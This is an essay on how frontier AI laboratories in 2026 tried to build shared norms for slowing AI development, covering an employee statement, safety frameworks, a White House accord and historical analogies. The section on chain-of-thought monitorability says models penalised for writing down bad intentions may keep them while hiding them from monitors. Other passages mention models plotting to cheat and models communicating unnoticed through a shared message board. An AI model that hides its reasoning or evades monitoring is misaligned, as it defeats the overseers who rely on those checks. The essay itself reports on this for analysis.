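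The list grew slowly after the first day. A July 29 copy of the statement's website listed 1,171 names, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 later that day. Notebookcheck reported 1,293 on July 30, by which time Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed. Willison reported 1,324 on August 2, and Clark put the total at about 1,337. About 85% of the signatures were there on the first day. The 2023 pause letter gathered nearly all of its signatures after publication, but anyone could sign that one.

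### What they meant by signing

Seventy of the signatories on the saved list left comments. These comments are the best evidence of what people meant by signing, but they come from only 6% of signatories, presumably those with the most to say.

Some wanted to slow down soon. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include "a near-future negotiated slowdown". Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down together. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager also at Anthropic, said it was "an insane and suicidal thing to do" to try to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

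Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good without proper care. He signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to one that governments rushed into during a crisis. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research was the right target, and he hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and was wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology.

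The signatories also disagreed about how to deal with other countries. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors carried on. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, pointed out that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and suggested working with it.

Even "slow down" meant different things. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said it meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not slowing the pace of research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing would involve.

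All of them could honestly sign, because Hadfield and Clyde only had to agree that the tools should exist. The list is therefore good evidence that these people wanted to be able to slow AI down, but poor evidence that they wanted to slow it down. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus on this point", which is fair if he meant only the letter's narrow request.

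Some signatories cared most about what colleagues would learn from the list. Schulman wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people at laboratories in China and America could all see that the others wanted to slow down. This is close to Chwe's account of the friends on the bus. But the list showed only that the signatories supported building the tools, while Klingner hoped for agreement on slowing down. It also included no Chinese laboratories, so it could not show what people there thought.

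### The objections

The text was too weak for some of the people who worry most. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of extinction, thought it was decent by 2024 standards but far from candid, according to The AI Daily Brief's paraphrase. Mowshowitz's point about drafting is a partial reply, since a franker text would probably have lost the support of some of the chief scientists. Soares still has a point, because a politician who read only the statement would not learn that some signatories feared for everyone's lives.

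Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler objection, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*: "It is their company. They could just stop." Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, replied that it asked the government to do something the laboratories could not do alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

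Later events partly supported each side. OpenAI paused its biggest training run in the summer and Anthropic postponed one in November, so a company can stop by itself for a while, but both delays lasted only weeks. After OpenAI's pause, outside testers told the company they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Sinofsky's objection is much stronger against a chief executive like Amodei than against an engineer, who can resign but can't stop a training run.

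Other critics thought the companies wanted rules that would hurt their competitors, since small firms might be unable to afford tests and audits that large ones could easily pay for. The timing of Anthropic's warnings also invited suspicion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June the company floated a worldwide slowdown days after filing to sell shares to the public. Critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous. The Next Web rightly says that nobody has proved this motive. Many signatories were not executives, and Krisciunas signed while objecting to this danger.

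Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, feared a global gatekeeper that would bind American companies and leave China free. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American laboratories slowed down. "Pacing the Frontier" requests an international effort to address this concern about China, but does not explain how to bring China in.

The AI Daily Brief was more worried about Washington. It argued that it was naive to expect careful technical debate from the people then making American AI policy, and warned that governments do not give back power once they have it. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines agreed in his comment that many proposals for a pause would put AI into a few hands, but he argued that this was a reason to start early, because a mechanism invented in a crisis is sure to be bad.

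### From the statement to Amodei's essay

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement after it appeared, although OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. That same day, although Meta's own chief scientist had just signed the statement, Zuckerberg told The New York Times that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

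The subject might have faded over the summer, but the news about Hugging Face got worse. In late August, METR published a 91-page report on the attack. According to Platformer, the report set off a new round of argument about pacing mechanisms. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use what was in effect a shared message board for months, and that the company noticed only after the attack. Many people became far more alarmed when they learned this.

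OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then went well beyond the statement he had signed. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same week, Jacob Coxon, who had also signed in July, announced his resignation from Anthropic.

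On September 12, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The July signatories had asked for the means to slow down. Amodei called on the industry to deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities until safety research could catch up, according to the summary in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

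Altman agreed the same day, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction, according to an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). Musk's support mattered because his company had been missing from the July list. The story does not name Zuckerberg as a supporter.

The most concrete promise of September came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both said they would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a laboratory and check how well it follows its own safety rules. They could see what worried staff before the staff had agreed on a public version, whereas an outsider who sees only a finished model has to rely on the company's account of how it was trained. OpenAI announced its arrangement in November. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called the people involved "somewhat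 embedded evaluators", which suggests that they had less access than employees.

Agreeing to slow down together may also be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei said the government would need to grant a narrow exemption before companies could have such talks. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google soon faced a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. If companies are afraid to slow down alone because of competition or together because of lawsuits, only the government can make a slowdown possible.

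President Trump was not willing to. He said he would do nothing to "stifle" AI and called claims about its risks a "hoax". But on September 29, he published a voluntary accord on safety practices with six companies, including Meta and xAI.

### October to December

Fear inside and around the companies rose again in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traces the rise to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's AI development, followed by similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. California unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories.

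OpenAI also suggested using perplexity to measure the pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. This is a small example of the technical tools that the July signatories wanted, and a company produced it without help from Washington, as Schulman had hoped. But a company would have to trust its rivals' figures before it slowed down because of them.

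On November 30, Amodei published a second part of his essay, proposing American laws. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and accept independent audits and embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government would be able to block dangerous training runs or releases.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

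Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the same day, proposing instead a shared limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The leaders still agreed that someone should set the pace, but they now proposed different ways to do it.

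David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and said its costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Supporters of regulation answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. By December 2, more than four months after the statement and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on pacing.

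### Did the statement change anyone's mind?

The statement may have persuaded people that AI was moving too fast, or it may only have revealed what they already thought. The same events may also have alarmed everyone at about the same time, regardless of the statement. These explanations can all be partly true, but the evidence does not support them equally.

The published list can't have persuaded most signatories, because about 85% had signed by the end of the first day. Colleagues who passed round the draft may have persuaded some of them in private, but none of the 70 commenters describes anything like this.

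There is better evidence that many signatories, especially senior ones, already held these views. Anthropic had argued in its June research that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, which is the statement's central claim. Joe Carlsmith, a signatory at Anthropic, linked in his comment to his March essay on restraining AI development. Hassabis had called for an international standards body before the statement came out, with support from Altman and Musk. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders already thought there was an "uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong.

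Only one of the 70 commenters, Walker Smith of Meta, mentions the break-in at Hugging Face, although it is the obvious candidate for a shared shock. OpenAI employees may have felt unable to discuss it, but that doesn't explain why almost no one at the other companies did. The AI Daily Brief considers the break-in "almost certainly" the main catalyst, and it clearly affected Altman. Mowshowitz, who is not a developer, wrote that before the break-in he would have called a forced slowdown premature, and that afterwards he thought OpenAI might have to halt and fix severe problems.

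Far more of them wrote about the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said things were moving a lot faster than he had expected even a year earlier. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training there, said models were doing more of his team's work every month. These people did change their minds, apparently because of what they saw at work. Staff at rival laboratories were seeing much the same thing, so it could have changed all their minds.

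People at Anthropic were about three times as likely to sign as people at OpenAI. Shared events can't explain this difference, since both groups had heard about the break-in and were watching AI speed up their work. Anthropic may have hired more people who were already worried, or its staff may have followed the founders who signed. The organisers may also just have had more contacts there.

The statement probably revealed more concern than it created, and much of that concern was recent. It may have had more effect on what people believed about one another's views than on their own views. Mowshowitz took it as strong evidence that support was greater than he and others had thought. By September, Amodei and Altman each knew that the other's company had publicly endorsed the idea of pacing, which may be one reason Altman could agree within hours.

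The organisers could settle part of the question, because they presumably know when each person signed. If hundreds signed before July 21, the break-in can't have been their reason. If nearly everyone signed in the following week, the break-in would look much more important than the comments suggest.

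## How shared views become rules of conduct

By the end of 2026, developers at rival laboratories knew much more about one another's views on pacing than they had a year earlier, but no norm obliged any of them to slow down. The laboratories do have one well-established norm about catastrophic risk, which has developed since 2023. Companies that train frontier models publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The custom spread quickly, but its most demanding part, a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, did not last.

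### What a norm needs besides agreement

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they hold two beliefs, which she and Sontuoso describe in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*. The first, an empirical expectation, is that other people will follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that other people think the rule ought to be followed.

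A person may follow a rule she thinks is useless because she believes that others follow it and would mind if she didn't. Marta, the invented researcher, submits her training runs to a safety review she considers useless. She would probably stop if she found out that half her colleagues skipped it, or that nobody minded. Conversely, everyone at a company may privately want longer safety tests, but there will be no norm if each of them expects the others to carry on as before.

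Suppose two competing laboratories each decide whether to finish their safety tests before a release or skip them. Each gains 3 if both test and 1 if both skip. If only one skips, it gains 4 and its rival gains nothing. Whatever its rival does, each laboratory gains more by skipping, so both skip and gain 1 instead of the 3 they would each have gained if both had tested.

Now suppose that staff and customers disapprove of a laboratory that skips testing while its rival tests, and that their disapproval lowers its payoff by 2. Nobody minds if both skip. Skipping alone is now worth only 2, so a laboratory will test if it expects its rival to test, but will still skip if it expects its rival to skip. If *p* is the chance that the rival tests, testing is worth 3*p* on average and skipping is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so testing is better only when *p* is above one half.

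More rivals make this harder. Suppose a laboratory thinks each rival is 80% likely to test, independently of the others, and that a single rival that skips testing can take everyone's customers. With three rivals, the chance that all of them test is 51%, so the laboratory tests. With four, the chance is 41%, so the laboratory skips testing, even though it still thinks each rival is likely to test.

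Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, studied which of the two expectations matters more. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Participants learned what earlier players had done, what those players thought was right, or both. When the two conflicted, participants' choices followed what they expected others to do, and what they expected others to approve of made no significant difference. The participants were dividing small sums in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to companies with billions at stake, though a company has, if anything, more reason to watch what its competitors do.

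If the result carries over, open letters provide the weaker influence on conduct. The July statement showed developers that many of their colleagues thought there should be tools for slowing down, but it gave them little reason to expect that anyone would slow down.

### How organisations come to resemble one another

Norms can also spread between companies. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three ways that organisations in the same field become alike. An organisation may give in to pressure from a government or someone else it depends on. It may imitate another organisation, especially when its goals are ambiguous or nobody understands the technology well. Or its staff may bring ideas from a professional background they share with staff at other organisations. DiMaggio and Powell call this third way "normative", but a norm in Bicchieri's sense can spread in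 any of the three ways.

DiMaggio and Powell got their idea about corporate conformity partly from watching consultants at WNET, New York's public television station. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that the station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it was under pressure to conform and avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. DiMaggio and Powell also noticed that organisations grow more alike as an industry becomes more professional and people move between employers. AI developers change employers often, and nobody fully understands what they are building, so imitation and professional ties probably matter a great deal among them.

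### The safety framework spreads

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to give serious help with, say, a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to delay development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

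METR, a testing non-profit with several former laboratory researchers on its staff, had been working on the same idea as Anthropic and published its own case for such policies the same month. The professional route therefore probably best explains the first step, since people who had worked together and worried about the same risks settled on the same kind of document.

OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both paired levels of dangerous capability with safeguards, much as Anthropic had. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for this, since it had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies would compete to be safer. It writes that the other two acted "within a few months", but Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's.

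Imitation is a good explanation for why the documents are similar, but it doesn't explain their timing as well. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI announced just before the summit opened that it was working on a framework. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

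At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the month of the deadline, which suggests that pressure from governments was a major reason they did so.

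The pressure was limited because the commitments included no penalty for breaking them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks. With only 12 companies in total, at least four of the original 16 signatories had apparently not produced anything Williams and Freund considered comparable.

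Lawmakers then turned part of the custom into law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require or expect the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. These rules make publishing a framework almost unavoidable, but they may also discourage companies from using the document that a court would read to promise more than the law requires.

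### The exceptions spread too

From the beginning, Anthropic's policy let it loosen its own restrictions in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund trace this exception through successive versions. The original version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that in that case it would press the American government to regulate.

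Its rivals made similar exceptions within the next six months. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised that April, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit making it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

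These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but they might not constrain OpenAI much. Suppose a careless rival's safeguards stop only 20% of attempts to misuse its model. OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards so that they stop 25% of attempts instead of 90%, and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, since anyone who wanted to do harm could already use the rival's model. This argument becomes easier for every other company to make as the least careful company's behavior gets worse.

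The three companies may have copied the exception from one another, or they may have reached it separately because they faced the same problem. Either way, they wrote Bicchieri's empirical expectation into policy. Each would follow the rule as long as it expected the others to, and each was preparing for the possibility that they would not.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the language that had implied it would pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety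 research.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals. The more demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop most states from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

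Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the laboratories' usual situation, a close race in which at least one competitor's safety is in doubt. A single secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from any duty to wait, as the fourth rival was in the example above.

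Besides competition, the obvious reason for the change, Anthropic's own review gives a reason that matters more for how views spread. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would create agreement about risk, because a model crossing one would provide evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly did not happen, because nobody could say for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A larger trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic supported, still gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

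A norm is hard to maintain when people can't tell whether someone has broken it, because they don't know when to disapprove. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to check too closely whether a model had reached a higher threshold. Williams and Freund note that the company had an incentive not to admit this, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Compliance had also been getting harder. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025 feasible at a reasonable cost. The next levels were likely to need protection against the world's best-resourced spies, which is "currently not possible" even for a willing company, according to a RAND report quoted by Anthropic. DiMaggio and Powell's three routes all make organisations more alike, so none of them explains why a company would abandon such a commitment. Ordinary competition was working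 against all three.

People disagree about how firmly Anthropic had bound itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, someone at the company pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if others did not follow. The same person conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not reverse. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and add that the company failed to correct it.

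Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Their anger is decent evidence that a norm had existed, at least in the sense that people thought Anthropic ought to keep its promise. The anger evidently did Anthropic less harm than keeping the promise might have.

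Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the rewrite at first. They came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a strict one that Anthropic would not follow, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. This seems reasonable, since imitation had already worked in both directions.

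In April, however, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and in November it postponed the first stage of a training run, though no clause required it to. OpenAI slowed down in August for reasons that did involve its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which the 2025 framework requires extra safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research projects related to Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

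A written threshold can still affect what a laboratory does, particularly when it has also been publicly embarrassed. But if a company decides for itself when to stop, its rivals can't count on it to stop.

### Papers written across laboratories

Researchers from competing companies can also try to set a standard by writing it together. They have to agree on every paragraph, which signing a letter doesn't require. An engineer can then show a manager that respected people at every rival laboratory recommend the same practice. This is DiMaggio and Powell's professional route, and it requires no promises from companies.

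The best example so far is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which about 40 researchers published in July 2025. They included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities, non-profits and the British government's AI Security Institute. Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. People, or another AI system, can read this text and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat on a task. The paper described this kind of monitoring as a valuable opportunity that might not last.

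There are several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. If they penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to keep the intentions but not write them down. If they reward only correct answers, its reasoning may gradually drift into shorthand that nobody can follow. Future models might also reason in strings of numbers, with no text to read. The researchers recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

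Some of these shared views have become practice, at least at OpenAI. Its researchers published tests for monitorability in December 2025. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it tests how readable its models' reasoning is both during training and before deployment. It also disclosed that it had held back a model, so its checks can stop a release, though unreadable reasoning alone might not be enough to do so.

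How much credit the joint paper deserves is unclear. In March 2025, four months before it appeared, OpenAI researchers had already advised developers not to train models directly on whether their written reasoning looked good. The July paper may mainly have recorded a view that many of its authors already held. It would still have been useful, because researchers at each company could learn from it that their counterparts elsewhere shared that view. Keeping reasoning readable has also required little sacrifice so far, since the models write out their reasoning anyway. The practice will be better tested if someone discovers that models which reason without words are faster or more capable. A laboratory that kept to readable text would then fall behind one that did not, as with the promise to pause.

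In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that the people in charge lose control of its progress. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper included tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. A forecast like this can bring beliefs closer together, or at least give people a common text to argue about. It is less suited to creating a norm than the paper on readable reasoning was, because developers can agree that something may happen by 2028 without knowing what they should do about it.

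### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing". The companies agreed to four layers of control:

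- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers fewer subjects than the safety frameworks but more of the American industry, since it includes xAI, which was absent from the July statement. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its auditor and presumably has a say in how the audit is done. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Competitors may therefore learn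 that an audit took place without learning the result, which gives them little basis for an empirical expectation.

No formal mechanism enforces any of this, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in effect means that people would disapprove of a company that broke it. Trump's own disapproval could hurt a company that wants government contracts or permission to build data centres, but only as long as he stays interested.

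The accord may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he will strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct. A company that falsely told the public it had independent audits could arguably be deceiving its customers, though it would be punished only for the false claim, not for having weak controls.

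The government has since added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will aim for the board committees to have met by then too. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, so these dates make it easier for the companies to see one another comply. The accord also leaves open the possibility of legislation, since the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

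### The biologists who paused

Molecular biologists worried about their own work before AI developers did. In the early 1970s, they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

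In July 1974, Berg and ten other prominent biologists published a letter in *Science* and other journals. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses. Other work in the field could continue. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

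The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Two Nobel laureates, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, opposed restrictions, although Watson had signed the 1974 letter. Lawyers at the meeting warned that scientists could be liable if somebody got hurt, and this warning is often credited with focusing the discussion. The participants replaced the pause with a scale that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, and they ruled out the most dangerous ones for the time being.

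Their agreement relied on goodwill only briefly. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the field's research in the United States, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Biologists could now expect their competitors to comply, because those competitors also needed NIH money.

The norm held, but whether it was well judged is disputed. The feared accidents did not happen, the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, and Watson came to think the episode had been a mistake. Defenders of the pause reply that nobody knew in 1974 that the accidents would not happen, and that the pause gave scientists time to find out.

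### The physicists who could not agree, and then did

In early 1939, physicists had just learned that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. In February, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was working on the same question, and suggested that they keep such results from the Germans.

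Joliot's team still published in March that uranium releases extra neutrons. Szilard's friends tried again by telegram, but Joliot turned them down. He believed in open science, his team wanted credit for its discovery, and he doubted that everyone else would stay silent, because news of related American work was already out. The physicists in New York then released the papers they had withheld. On April 22, the Paris team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

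Szilard's proposal needed only a few groups to agree, and several of the people involved were friends. But Szilard had no official standing, and one refusal was enough to end the proposal. Enrico Fermi, his colleague in New York, had disliked secrecy from the start and went along reluctantly. Szilard had little evidence to give Joliot that others would comply, and Joliot did not think they should, so neither of Bicchieri's conditions was met.

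The same idea worked a year later, when Europe was at war. By June 1940 the Germans had occupied Paris and Joliot's closest collaborators had fled to Britain. In the United States, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors sent it papers on uranium before publishing them. If the committee thought a paper dangerous, the author was asked to withhold it. Journals recorded when each paper had arrived so that its author could claim credit after the war. In May 1940 Louis Turner submitted a paper on how uranium might yield a new bomb material, and the *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the original date.

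Breit's scheme solved the two problems that had caused Szilard's effort to fail, because editors could see whether physicists were complying and those who complied no longer lost the credit. But the absence of papers was still noticeable. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing anything about fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

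The physicists who agreed in 1940 to keep their nuclear research secret are a doubtful model for anyone who wants to slow AI down. They wanted their own side to get the bomb first, and their work sped up while it was secret. Frontier AI laboratories can easily adopt the same kind of secrecy.

| | Biologists, 1974–75 | Physicists, 1939 | Physicists, 1940 | Frontier laboratories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
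| **Who had to agree** | A small academic field | A few research groups | American physicists and journal editors | A dozen or more companies, some in China |
| **Main rivals** | Other universities | Other groups, and Germany | Germany, by then at war with Britain | Each other, and other countries |
| **Shared funder or gatekeeper** | The NIH | None | Journals and Breit's committee | None |
| **Commercial stakes** | Small but growing | Small | Small | Very large |
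| **Cost of complying** | A few months' delay to some experiments | Credit for a discovery | Delayed publication, with credit preserved | Customers, investors and staff |

Having few parties evidently helps but is not enough, since the 1939 attempt failed even though only a few groups had to agree. A shared gatekeeper seems to matter more. Both agreements that held soon had one, unlike the 1939 attempt. The frontier laboratories raise money from many different investors, none of whom can tell the whole industry to wait. Governments are the most likely gatekeepers, and the July signatories, Anthropic in its rewritten policy and Amodei in his essays all ended up turning to them.

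The largest difference may be commercial. The biologists settled their rules before many of them had a financial stake in gene splicing. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, but Genentech, the first big company built on it, was founded only in 1976, after Asilomar. The AI laboratories already had products, investors and rivals when they wrote their first safety frameworks.

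Two cases can't prove which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the cases also differed in other ways. The biologists feared an accident that would harm everyone, including themselves, and the physicists feared a particular enemy, whereas AI developers fear both to some extent.

### The second Asilomar

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to the same conference centre. It chose the place to invoke the biologists' example. The group discussed a long list of proposed principles, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. It published these as the Asilomar AI Principles and invited others to sign.

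Under one principle, efforts to prevent a risk should match the harm it could do, which resembles the biologists' scale of containment. Under another, headed "Race Avoidance", teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The participants thus agreed that racing was a problem more than six years before Anthropic made its pledge, which the same problem later undid.

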